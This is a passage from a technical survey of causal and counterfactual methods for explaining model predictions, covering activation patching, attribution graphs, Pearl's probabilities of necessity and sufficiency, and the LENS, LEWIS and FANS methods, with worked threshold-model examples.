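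They tried this on photographs of celebrities, with a classifier that labels people as young or old. Among people classed as young who did not have grey hair, adding grey hair switched the label in 32% of cases (58% for men and 18% for women). Adding glasses switched it in 0.2%. These results give an auditor specific effects to investigate. A pixel map for two of the photographs highlighted a man's chin and the area around a woman's eyes, but did not show what about those areas mattered. The effect of grey hair may be somewhat inflated, because the generator produced poorer images when it added grey hair.

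An explanation that treats concepts as independent can miss the effect one concept has through others. In one photograph of a woman, making her old without changing her hair or adding glasses left the model's label at "young", but adding grey hair or glasses as well switched it to "old". Because age leads to grey hair and glasses in some people, the probability that making her old would switch the label was 12%. When the calculation treated the concepts as independent, the probability was zero.

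Bjøru and colleagues also compared their scores with TCAV's on a classifier of attractiveness. For women classed as unattractive, TCAV gave arched eyebrows 0.995, its highest score. Adding arched eyebrows to the photographs of young women in this group switched the label in only 3% of cases. Part of the gap may come from correlated concepts, as with the coloured bars. The two numbers also measure different things, since a change can raise the classifier's score in nearly every image but seldom by enough to switch the label.

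The framework assumes that the listed concepts are independent of everything left out, an assumption the wader example violates. The experiments used only some of the photographs' 40 labelled attributes. One of those left out for the age classifier was a receding hairline, which is associated with age. In the implementation, w is the whole original image, so it also contains the listed concepts. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge this violation and rely on the generator to overwrite the old concept values. They checked this by looking at the pictures, but a failure would matter most for concepts that nobody thought to list.

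### Removing and restoring internal components

Researchers who study how a network computes its output face a similar problem with its internal parts, such as single neurons or the attention heads that move information between words. Their great advantage is that they can set any component to any value. They usually do this by activation patching, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates with a language model that continues "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Researchers run the model on the plural phrase and store one component's activation. They then run it on the singular phrase, replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model's preference for "is" shrinks, the component contributed to that preference.

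This version removes the component's information about the singular and leaves everything else intact, so it tests whether the component is necessary. The reverse version runs the model on the plural phrase and inserts the component's activation from the singular one, so only that component has the original information. If the model predicts "is" again, the component is sufficient.

The two tests can disagree completely. Suppose that two components, A and B, each carry the information that the subject is singular. In one network either of them is enough to produce "is", and in another both are required:

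| | Remove A or B | Restore only A or only B |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | "is" remains | "is" returns |
| Both are required | "is" disappears | "is" does not return |

In the first network, removal suggests that neither component matters. In the second, restoration suggests the same.

### Causes that hide one another

The first row of the table is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient to produce the effect. Mueller argues that researchers who remove one component at a time will systematically miss such causes. Networks often contain redundant parts, since engineers can delete many of them with little loss of performance. A single saturating neuron can create this problem. If A and B each push it close to its maximum, removing one of them hardly changes its activation.

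A related case is preemption, where B becomes active only when A fails. Researchers have found attention heads in language models that behave like B, and call them backup heads. Removing A and then testing B reveals the backup, but no order of removing and testing helps when A and B act at the same time.

Mueller recommends running both tests, as Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda had proposed before him. This finds A and B in either row of the table, but it can still miss components. In the threshold model from the section on interactions, the output is 1 if x1 is present together with x2 or x3. If the three inputs are components that are all present, removing x2 changes nothing because x3 is still there, and restoring x2 alone changes nothing because x1 is missing. Neither test detects x2, although x1 and x2 together are sufficient. Detecting it requires removing x3 and then x2, or restoring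 x1 and x2 together, and a large network has too many such sets to try them all. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause handles overdetermination in theory by allowing changes to several variables, but it does not shorten the search.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Mueller acknowledges that preemption has been found in large language models, but that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in them. When several components push an output in the same direction, their effects often add up, in which case removing any one of them measurably changes the output. The risk of missing components is greater when researchers discard every component whose individual effect falls below a threshold. Mueller adds that these omissions may not be random, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

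### Chains that do not carry dependence through

Mueller's other problem is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In a chain of components, C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Suppose that on a cold day the boiler in the household from earlier sections burns 12 cubic metres of gas and keeps the rooms at 20 °C. The room temperature depends on the gas burned, because the rooms would have been colder if the boiler had burned only 3 cubic metres. The gas burned depends on the weather, because the boiler would have burned less on a mild day. But the room temperature does not depend on the weather, because the rooms would still have been at 20 °C on a mild day.

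An analyst who tests every variable for its effect on the temperature would include the boiler in the explanation and leave out the weather. That account would be correct but incomplete, because it would not explain why the boiler was running. Mueller expects such causal chains to be normal in neural networks, where information usually reaches the output by many routes.

Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. Earlier researchers had mapped the components responsible for this behaviour and found a feature in one layer that promotes the next number in a sequence. Their map included nothing that led to this feature, because they had kept only components that affected the final output. When Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target, he found a chain from features for particular numbers to features for series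 of numbers, and then to features for increasing series.

Including every such local link would make the map too large to read. Mueller also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflected his choice of texts more than how the model counts. He advises keeping some of the local links and using varied texts to filter out accidental ones. To edit a model, someone may need only the components that affect the output, but predicting its behaviour on new inputs also requires knowing what activates them.

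### What attribution graphs hold fixed

Attribution graphs are meant to show such chains for a single answer from a language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method approximates parts of the model with features that people can interpret, and draws arrows showing how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. To make these contributions add up exactly, it holds some of the model's internal quantities, most importantly the attention patterns, at their values from the original run.

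An attention head does two jobs, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe as separate units. One determines where to look and the other what information to carry. For the word at position i, the head computes a score for each word j up to that position:

score(i, j) = xi · W · xj

Here xi and xj are the model's internal states at the two positions, and W is a learned matrix. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are the attention pattern, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the information it carries from each word.

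Suppose a model has to continue "The manager who praised the nurses" with "is" or "are". An attention head carries +1 (singular) from "manager" and −1 (plural) from "nurses", with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Its output is 0.8, which favours "is". If we hold the weights fixed, "manager" contributes +0.9 and "nurses" contributes −0.1, which sum to that output.

But the weights may depend on "who", which marks the nurses as part of a subordinate clause. Suppose the weights would be 0.3 and 0.7 without this word. The output would then be −0.4, which favours "are". The graph gives "who" no credit for its effect on the weights, because the method holds them at 0.9 and 0.1. The word is a context variable in the strict sense, because it determines whether "manager" can have its effect. When the interesting part of a computation is how the weights are set, a graph of this kind can leave out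 most of it.

One remedy is to attribute the score to pairs of features, as *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) does. This is possible if each internal state is a sum of features, because the score is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of a feature at position i and a feature at position j. In the example, this could show that a feature for "main subject" at the word "manager" attracts the head's attention. Like the interaction scores for inputs, the method produces far more numbers than a list of single features. It also explains only the score before softmax, while the final weight on "manager" also depends on the scores of all the other words.

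### Keeping only the cited components

Given these omissions, the cited components may not be enough to produce the answer. The direct test is to keep them, replace the rest and check whether the answer stays the same. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains its component scores for this test. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and keeps the k components with the highest scores. It gradually replaces the others with their values from a contrasting input, and adjusts the scores to recover the original answer. The resulting ranking gives a set of components for each k, and each set contains all the smaller ones.

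The kept components recompute their activations from the altered components before them, so attention patterns can change during the test. The method can also score whole attention heads, but a high score shows only that a head matters. It does not separate the effect of which positions the head attends to from the effect of the information it moves from them.

In a benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best. The benchmark measures how strongly a network reduced to the located components favours the right answer over the wrong one, as a fraction of the full network's preference, and averages this over component sets of different sizes. On average, then, the reduced networks favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the full ones did. The located components are more than sufficient for the answer,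 but they do not reproduce the model's behaviour, because they leave out components that weaken this preference. Arora and colleagues criticise the measure for this reason. They add another, based only on whether the right answer still wins, that gives more weight to small sets, and their method did well on that too.

This kind of training still does not produce a complete list of causes. If A and B are each enough on their own, adding B to a set that already contains A gains nothing, so B can rank low.

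Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested sufficiency in five language models of modest size. They had each model answer questions directly and again after writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. At the position where the model gives its answer, they translated its internal state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. The features active in both runs were the cited ones. They then replaced the state in the direct run with the contribution of the cited features alone and measured

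recovery = (p_kept − p_zero) / (p_original − p_zero)

where p is the probability of the model's original answer and p_zero is that probability when the whole state is set to zero. A recovery of 1 means that the cited features bring back the full probability.

On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the average recovery was 1.05, compared with 0.45 for random sets of the same number of active features. A value above 1 means that the answer became more probable than in the intact model, probably because the omitted features had worked against it. The averages hide a large difference between models:

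| Model | Recovery, cited features | Recovery, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.05 to 1.23 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.14 to 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.02 to 1.08 | 0.92 to 0.94 |

For Qwen3-8B, the result is impressive because other features from the same state are almost useless. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly any set of that size is enough, so the high recovery shows little about the cited features in particular. On one dataset, the cited set contained about 13 of the 18 active features, so a random set of 13 would include about ten of the cited ones.

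Wang and colleagues tested necessity by subtracting the cited features and leaving the rest. On the same dataset, this lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 0.64 in Qwen3-8B but only 0.15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Overlap in function among Llama's features, as in the first row of the table for A and B, would explain both the low necessity and the high recovery from random sets. The experiment does not establish this overlap because it did not test whether separate sets of features are each sufficient.

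Even a recovery of 1 does not show that the cited features contain everything the answer depends on. The test changes the model's state at only one position in one layer, and later layers can still get information from the rest of the question through attention. The comparison with zero is also questionable. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider it unprincipled to set an activation to zero unless the unit's normal resting value is zero. This exception covers the features of a sparse autoencoder but not a model's whole internal state.

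Other researchers use "sufficient" for a much weaker result. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that are active when a model solves a mathematics problem in English but not when it fails on the same problem in another language. They call a set of features sufficient if strengthening it improves the answers in the other language, and necessary if suppressing it makes the English answers worse. They say that neither term implies logical sufficiency or necessity.

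In one of their experiments, strengthening the features raised a model's accuracy in Korean from 49.2% to 52.4%. Its accuracy in English was 56.9%, and suppressing the features lowered this to 50.2%, while suppressing random features lowered it only to 55.1%. The features evidently help solve the problems, but they are not sufficient in Wang and colleagues' sense, because strengthening them closes less than half of the gap between Korean and English. In Vietnamese, the selected features raised accuracy from 48.2% to 51.8%, but random features raised it to 52.3%. Song and colleagues also require that random features not have the same effect, so the selected features meet their standard in Korean but not in Vietnamese.

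## Measuring how sufficient and how necessary the highest-scored features are

Wang and colleagues tested a language model's internal features by keeping them and replacing the rest, and then by removing them and keeping the rest. The same two tests apply to a model's inputs. People who read an attribution usually take the two or three highest-scored features as the reason for the prediction. They are right if those features are sufficient, meaning the prediction stays the same when the other features change, or necessary, meaning the prediction would have been different without them. Sufficiency and necessity are matters of degree, and Pearl defined probabilities that measure them.

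### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Let X be a possible cause, with value x when it is present and x′ when it is absent, and let Y be an outcome with values y and y′. Y_x is the value Y would take under the intervention do(X = x).

- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y_x = y | X = x′, Y = y′). Among cases with neither the cause nor the outcome, it is the share in which adding the cause would produce the outcome.
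- The probability of necessity is P(Y_x′ = y′ | X = x, Y = y). Among cases with both, it is the share in which removing the cause would remove the outcome.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is P(Y_x = y, Y_x′ = y′). Among all cases, it is the share in which the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it.

The threshold model returns 1 if x1 and at least one of x2 and x3 are on. If each input is on half the time, independently of the others, the eight possible combinations are equally common. Three of them give an output of 1: (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1).

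The cause here is x2 = 1. Three inputs have x2 off and an output of 0: (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Switching x2 on changes the output only for (1, 0, 0), so the probability of sufficiency is 1/3. Two inputs have x2 on and an output of 1: (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Switching x2 off changes the output only for (1, 1, 0), so the probability of necessity is 1/2. The output is 1 with x2 on and 0 with x2 off only if x1 is on and x3 is off, which happens in a quarter of all cases.

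These probabilities describe groups of cases. For a single known input to a deterministic model, the answer is yes or no. For example, at (1, 1, 1), switching x1 off changes the output, but switching x2 off does not.

### Two simpler proportions

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define both notions without counterfactuals. They start from a factor c, meaning any condition that an input can meet, such as x2 = 1, and a chosen distribution of comparison cases:

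sufficiency = P(f = y | c holds)

necessity = P(c holds | f = y)

They compare these to the precision and recall of a rule that predicts y whenever c holds. Precision is the share of the rule's predictions that are right, and recall is the share of all the cases with output y that the rule catches. In the threshold model, the two sets of definitions give these values:

| | x1 = 1 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
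| Sufficiency, Pearl | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Sufficiency, Watson and colleagues | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Necessity, Pearl | 1 | 1/2 |
| Necessity, Watson and colleagues | 1 | 2/3 |
| Necessity and sufficiency, Pearl | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The sufficiency of x2 differs between the two measures because Pearl's includes only cases that lack both the cause and the outcome. The simpler proportion also includes (1, 1, 1), where x3 would have produced the output anyway.

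Pearl defines necessity by what would have happened without the cause, while Watson and colleagues define it by how many of the ways to reach an outcome involve the factor. They show that their framework can also express Pearl's necessity, as the sufficiency of the cause's absence for the opposite outcome, but that Pearl has no counterpart to their version.

Their version can mislead a reader who takes it for a causal effect. Suppose the threshold model gets a fourth input that it ignores and that is on in 90% of cases. Of the cases with an output of 1, 90% have this input on, so its necessity is 0.9. Pearl's probability of necessity is zero, because switching the input off never changes the output. The simpler proportions are informative only when compared with how common the factor and the outcome are.

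### A Shapley value as an average gain in sufficiency

Watson and colleagues also prove that Shapley values are built out of sufficiencies. Suppose the model's output is 0 or 1 and the output to explain is 1. The value function v(S) is then an average of zeros and ones, which equals the probability of a 1:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ] = P( f(x_S, X_R) = 1 )

This is the probability that the features in S keep the prediction when the others vary, which is the sufficiency of S. The proof works for marginal, conditional and interventional value functions alike, each of which gives its own version of sufficiency. (If the output to explain is 0, the sufficiency is 1 − v(S) and the gains change sign.)

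The Shapley formula averages v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), so the score of feature i is the average amount by which adding i raises the sufficiency of a set. In the threshold model, with each input on half the time, the sufficiencies are:

| Features held at 1 | Sufficiency for the output 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| x1 | 3/4 |
| x2 or x3 alone | 1/2 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/2 |
| x1 and x2, or x1 and x3 | 1 |
| all three | 1 |

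The Shapley values are 0.46 for x1 and 0.08 each for x2 and x3, which add up to 1 − 3/8. The table shows that holding x1 and x2 fixed guarantees the prediction. You can't tell this from their Shapley values, which add up to 0.54, because the averaging used to compute them removes that information.

### Sufficiency depends on what else is usually there

The value of 3/4 for x1 depends on how often x2 and x3 are on. With x1 on, the prediction fails only if x2 and x3 are both off, which happens a quarter of the time if each is on half the time. If each is on a tenth of the time, both are off in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, so x1 preserves the prediction with a probability of only 0.19. In the beetle example, the right temperature nearly guarantees long wings if both mutations are common in the population, but seldom produces them if both are rare.

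With a baseline of zero, x1 keeps its score of 2/3 in both populations, because that attribution compares (1, 1, 1) only with (0, 0, 0) and mixtures of the two. A score that averages over the population does change, but the change doesn't show how far the sufficiency of x1 has fallen. When x2 and x3 become rarer and x1 is still on half the time, the sufficiency of x1 falls by three quarters, but its Shapley value falls by only a fifth, from 0.46 to 0.37. The values of x2 and x3 each rise from 0.08 to 0.27.

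### Searching for counterfactuals

In 2021, Mothilal and Tan tested how sufficient and how necessary the top features are on trained models. They used three common datasets. Adult-Income has eight features for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, German-Credit has 20 for predicting credit risk, and LendingClub has eight for predicting whether a borrower will repay. They ranked the features with LIME and SHAP for 200 test cases from each dataset. They then used two programs to search for between one and eight counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that get a different prediction. One program, DiCE, looks for counterfactuals that differ from one another. The other, based on a method by Wachter and colleagues, restarts the same search from random points.

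To measure the necessity of a feature, they let the program change only that feature and recorded the share of the requested counterfactuals that it found. To measure sufficiency, they fixed the feature and let the program change everything else:

sufficiency = share found with all features free − share found with this feature fixed

If a feature were enough to hold the prediction in place, fixing it would make the search fail and the measure would be high.

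The top features had low necessity and low sufficiency. In German-Credit, the necessity of each of the top three was below 50% and often below 30%, while changing the features outside the top three produced nearly every counterfactual requested. The same pattern was milder in Adult-Income. Sufficiency was near zero in both datasets, even for the highest-ranked feature.

LendingClub was different because one feature dominates it, a loan grade that the lender assigns from the credit score and other information. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but the measured sufficiency of the top feature stayed under 20% with DiCE. Sufficiency was higher with the other program only because that program had trouble finding several distinct counterfactuals.

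### Whether one counterfactual is a fair test

These results show that the top features seldom guarantee a prediction, but not how often fixing those features preserves it. In the threshold model, suppose that x2 and x3 are each independently on 90% of the time. Fixing x1 then preserves the prediction in 99% of cases. But turning off both x2 and x3 still changes the prediction, and a competent search will find this counterfactual. If the search has to find only one counterfactual, it succeeds whether or not x1 is fixed, so the measured sufficiency of x1 is 1 − 1 = 0.

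In theory, Mothilal and Tan define sufficiency as the share of settings in which the feature value leads to the prediction, but their experiment searches for exceptions instead. This search suits someone who fears an adversary or wants a guarantee, but it is too strict for a doctor who wants to know whether the cited symptoms usually lead to the same diagnosis.

The number of values a feature can take limits its necessity score, regardless of the model. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can produce at most one distinct counterfactual. If the program requests eight, the feature's necessity cannot exceed 12.5%. The results for a single requested counterfactual avoid this problem, and they still show that changing one top feature usually can't reverse a prediction in German-Credit. The comparison with the remaining features is also uneven because it sets one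 feature against 17. Mothilal and Tan acknowledge that the number of features probably contributed to the result.

A low-ranked feature can also change a prediction that is close to the cut-off. In another of their examples, the model returns 1 if 0.45x1 + 0.1x2 ≥ 0.5, and both inputs are 1, so the sum is 0.55. LIME and SHAP give x1 a much higher score, but lowering only x2 to 0.49 also changes the output. Attributions and counterfactuals therefore often pick out different features without either being wrong. In German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most often were ranked 13th and 18th on average by LIME. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applies the measures of sufficiency and necessity to models that assess exploration prospects.

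### The choice of comparison cases

Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria* that a fairer test would cover every feature and its rank, not just the top three. They also suspect that the outcome depends on which cases the attribution method uses for comparison.

They trained linear classifiers on three sets of medical records. For each patient, they used similar cases to compute proportions close to Pearl's probabilities of sufficiency and necessity. For sufficiency, they took cases with a different prediction, gave them the patient's value of one feature, and counted how many switched to the patient's prediction. For necessity, they took cases with the same feature value and prediction as the patient, changed the value, and counted how many switched to another prediction. They compared the feature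 rankings from these proportions with those of SHAP, LIME and DiCE, using a correlation coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

On the heart disease records, SHAP's ranking correlated at 0.62 with the sufficiency ranking when SHAP compared the patient with people who had the opposite prediction, and at 0.21 when it compared the patient with people who had the same prediction. Pawar and colleagues found the best agreement for LIME when the comparison cases were balanced between the two predictions.

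Engineers can therefore bring an attribution closer to sufficiency by choosing the baseline from cases that had the opposite outcome. But this setting is favourable to attributions. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum before applying its cut-off, so features interact only through the cut-off, and the experiments treated the features as independent. Even then, the best correlation on the heart disease records was well short of 1.

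For each k from 1 to 9, Watson and colleagues compared SHAP's k highest-ranked features with the most sufficient set of k features that their own method could find. They used classifiers for German credit data (50 cases) and spam emails (25 cases). To measure sufficiency, they inserted each set's feature values into other cases and recorded how often the model then gave the prediction they wanted to explain. SHAP's features were less sufficient at every size.

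Their method was bound to do at least as well, because it chooses sets by the same measure that the comparison uses. Still, the gap means that the k features with the highest individual scores are often not the k that work best together, as one would expect when features interact or duplicate one another.

### LENS: reporting sets instead of scores

The method behind that comparison is LENS, short for Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency. It replaces the list of scores with a list of small sets that are each nearly sufficient:

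1. Build comparison cases by mixing values from the input with values from other cases.
2. List all the candidate sets of features in order of preference, normally with smaller sets before the larger ones that contain them.
3. Go through the list, skip any set that contains one already accepted, and estimate the sufficiency of each remaining set. Accept it if the sufficiency reaches a threshold τ, such as 0.9.
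4. Calculate what share of the cases with the explained output satisfy at least one accepted set. This is the combined necessity of the list.

In the threshold model, with each input on half the time and τ = 0.9, LENS rejects x1 alone because its sufficiency is 0.75, and accepts {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. The combined necessity of the two pairs is 1, since every case with an output of 1 satisfies at least one of them. Together, the pairs show that x1 is required and that x2 and x3 are interchangeable. If the user lowers τ to 0.7, LENS accepts x1 alone and skips the pairs, so the explanation no longer shows the interaction.

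Watson and colleagues prove that LENS finds all the minimal sets and no others if the sufficiencies are exact. They also compare it with Anchors, an earlier method that looks for a single rule under which the prediction nearly always stays the same. On 100 loan applications with a target of 0.9, the rules from Anchors fell short in 14% of cases, while the sets from LENS always met the target.

They also used LENS to examine a film review that a network had wrongly classified as positive. With its common words removed, the review read "read book forget movie". LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" together were sufficient for the positive prediction, and that replacing any one of them with "plate" made the prediction negative. The usual placeholder for an unknown word would not have worked as a replacement, because the network classified the placeholder itself as positive.

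The main obstacle is the number of feature sets to search. Ten features have 1,023 non-empty subsets and 30 have more than a billion, so LENS cannot work directly on images. Watson and colleagues answer that people could not use an explanation with so many parts anyway. For the spam emails, they grouped the text into a few units, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence. This keeps the search short, but the explanation can no longer show which words within a unit mattered.

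### LEWIS: estimating the probabilities from records

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, keep Pearl's definitions and estimate the probabilities from past decisions. Their system, LEWIS, needs a causal graph and a record of inputs and outputs, but no access to the algorithm. It calculates all three of Pearl's probabilities for a whole population, a chosen group or an individual. In one example, credit history has a necessity score of 53% for an applicant whose loan was approved, meaning there is a 53% chance that a worse history would have led to a refusal.

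Records never show what would have happened to the same applicant with a different history. LEWIS gets round this by assuming monotonicity, which means that improving a feature never turns an approval into a refusal. Suppose that a lender approves 90% of applicants with savings and 60% of those without, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. If savings never hurt, then out of every 100 applicants

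- 60 would get the loan with or without savings;
- 30 would get it only with savings;
- 10 would be refused either way.

Of 90 approved applicants with savings, 30 would have been refused without them, so the necessity of savings is 1/3. Of 40 refused applicants without savings, 30 would have been approved with them, so the sufficiency is 3/4. The probability that savings are both necessary and sufficient is 30%.

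If a confounder C, such as age, affects both savings and approval, LEWIS compares people of the same age. With y for approval, y′ for refusal, x for savings and x′ for none, the necessity is

[ Σ P(y′ | c, x′) P(c | x) − P(y′ | x) ] / P(y | x)

where the sum runs over the values c of the confounder. Without monotonicity, the data give only a range. In the savings example, up to ten applicants might be approved only without savings, in which case 40 would be approved only with them. The necessity could then be anywhere from 33% to 44%, and the sufficiency anywhere from 75% to 100%.

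On the German credit data, LEWIS gave credit history and checking account status nearly perfect sufficiency and low necessity. Galhotra and colleagues explain that several features favour a good rating, so losing one of them seldom reverses it. Mothilal and Tan had found sufficiency near zero on a version of the same data, but the two studies used different models and measured sufficiency differently. LEWIS estimates how often a better value would turn a refusal into an approval, while Mothilal and Tan's programs searched for any combination of other changes that would reverse the prediction. LEWIS also reports each feature's highest score over all pairs of values, so a feature can rank high because of one extreme pair.

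LEWIS can show how a feature's effect depends on a context variable. In the German data, moving a checking account from overdrawn to more than 200 marks was more likely to reverse a refusal for older applicants than for younger ones. Galhotra and colleagues suggest that younger applicants often lack the credit history they would also need for approval. A single score for the checking account would hide this difference.

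Like causal Shapley values, LEWIS intervenes on the real features, so it can also score variables that the algorithm never receives. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose pricing algorithm did not receive customers' incomes but charged more to those far from competing stores, who tended to be poorer.

They checked the estimates on artificial credit data with a known causal model, where the scores came close to the true values. When they made the effect of age non-monotonic, the scores stayed within 5% of the true values as long as their measure of the violation of monotonicity was below 0.25. On real data, they could only compare the results with earlier studies and common sense. The artificial data also met the method's hardest requirement, a correct causal graph. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) applies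 the scores to credit ratings and uses causal discovery to find the graph.

### FANS: testing on similar cases

A sufficient set can still contain useless features. In *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) note that fuel, oxygen and heat are sufficient for a fire, and remain sufficient when a sold-out ice-cream shop is added to the set. They criticise LENS and LEWIS for using sufficiency or necessity alone, because neither measure penalises such additions by itself. The criticism applies more to a sufficiency score used alone than to LENS, which skips any set that contains a smaller set it has already accepted.

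The FANS method scores a set of features by the probability of necessity and sufficiency. The motivating example is a model that returns 1 if x1 − x2 is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The model returns 0 for every mixture of the two, so the usual methods give all three features a score of zero, although the model ignores only x3. FANS also tests other cases near the input, and in some of them changing x1 changes the output.

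FANS treats disturbing a set of features as the cause and a change in the prediction as the effect. "Sufficient" and "necessary" therefore swap places, because if disturbing the features is sufficient to change the prediction, their original values were necessary for the original prediction. FANS scores a set S with two tests, each with two stages.

- **Sufficiency of the disturbance.** FANS selects cases that resemble the input in the features outside S and whose prediction stays the same when it disturbs those outside features. It then disturbs S in these cases and counts how often the prediction changes.
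- **Necessity of the disturbance.** FANS selects cases that resemble the input in S and whose prediction changes when it disturbs S. It then disturbs the outside features instead and counts how often the prediction stays the same.

The final score is the sum of the two proportions, each weighted by how common its starting situation is. In both tests, the first stage accounts for what is already known about a case, as Pearl's definitions require, and the second stage applies an intervention.

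Chen and colleagues tested FANS on three image datasets and three networks of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. On one citation network, removing the features FANS selected changed 76% of the predictions, compared with 52% for integrated gradients, the next best method. Keeping only the selected features preserved every prediction on all three networks. On images, the gains on one widely used measure were small. For example, FANS scored 63.6 on colour photographs and integrated gradients scored 63.5.

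Only one of the six datasets has a known correct explanation. On that dataset, FANS recovered 58% of the correct features and the best competitor recovered 62%. The other measures mostly score an explanation by whether it changes or preserves predictions, which is close to what FANS optimises, so its lead on them is less surprising.

Under the definition, the neighbourhood size and the cut-off for a "changed" prediction should be chosen to maximise the score. FANS sets both by rules of thumb, and Chen and colleagues call this its main limitation. FANS also takes "not disturbing S" to mean "disturbing everything outside S", which is only one of many alternatives.

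### A scale between sufficiency and necessity

Instead of multiplying out probabilities, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, measure how far the model's average output moves. With R for the features outside S, a set S has two errors:

sufficiency error = | f(x) − v(S) |

necessity error = | v(R) − v(none) |

The sufficiency error is small if S alone nearly reproduces the output. The necessity error is small if the features outside S, used alone, give an output near the overall average. This is a demanding kind of necessity because it requires those features to carry almost no information about the output.

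In the threshold model, when each input is on half the time, {x1, x2} has a sufficiency error of zero. Its necessity error is 1/8, because x3 alone raises the average output from 3/8 to 1/2. Only the full set of three inputs has zero error on both measures.

The method searches for a set, up to a chosen size, that minimises

α × sufficiency error + (1 − α) × necessity error

where the user picks α between 0 and 1. If the minimum is ε, the sufficiency error is at most ε/α and the necessity error at most ε/(1 − α). There is also a link to Shapley values. If S and R are the only two players in the game, and the value of a set is minus its sufficiency error, then the Shapley value of S is at least |f(x) − v(none)| minus the combined error at α = ½. Searching for a small combined error thus raises a guaranteed minimum for the Shapley value of the whole set, which is different from adding up the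 scores of its members.

In practice, the choice of α affects which features make up the best set. For 100 people in a Californian income dataset with ten features, the best set of three features changed steadily as Bharti and colleagues shifted the weight from necessity to sufficiency.

Bharti and colleagues then tested a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. On 20 scans that the network had classed as positive, integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two other methods often marked regions that were sufficient for the prediction, but none found small necessary regions. The sets that the researchers optimised for sufficiency marked one or two bleeds but never all of them, since one large bleed was enough for a positive prediction. The sets optimised for necessity included at least part of every bleed. A doctor who saw only the sufficient region could conclude that the network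 had missed the other bleeds.

The necessity result is weaker than it looks. Masking the necessary region in one scan lowered the network's output to about 0.64, which is its output for the average scan used as filler. This satisfies the paper's definition of necessity exactly. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the network would still diagnose a bleed.

A second experiment used a network that recognises smiles in photographs of celebrities. The sufficient region was the mouth. When a generator redrew the rest of the face, the network still detected a smile. But the mouth was not necessary, because when the generator kept the rest of the face and redrew the mouth, it drew another smile. The necessary region also included the dimples and the eyes, and after the generator redrew all of these, about half the faces no longer smiled.

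The generator fills in what usually accompanies the visible part of the face, as the conditional value function does. The mouth counts as unnecessary because smiling eyes normally come with a smiling mouth, not because the network can do without one. Pasting in a neutral mouth might have changed the prediction. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that the filler affects the result and leave choosing a good one to future work. They note that finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable for general models, so on images they solved an approximate version that lets each pixel be partly included.

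## Sets of features that guarantee a prediction

Some researchers accept only the extreme case of sufficiency, in which the chosen features preserve the prediction whatever the other inputs are. A set S of feature values is then sufficient for the label f(x) if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S

The full input always passes this test, so the definition needs a second condition. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if you drop any one of its features. Many papers call it an abductive explanation.

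The threshold model at (1, 1, 1) has two sufficient reasons, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. If x1 and x2 are fixed at 1, the weighted sum is at least 0.5 whatever x3 is, so the output is always 1. The same holds for x1 and x3. No smaller set works, because (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both give 0. Sufficient reasons therefore distinguish this model from the additive model g, which has the same Shapley values but only one sufficient reason for an output of 1, {x1, x2, x3}.

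Sufficient reasons are the same in every population, but LENS's results depend on how often each input is on. LENS found the same two pairs when each input was on half the time, but it would accept x1 alone if x2 and x3 were nearly always on.

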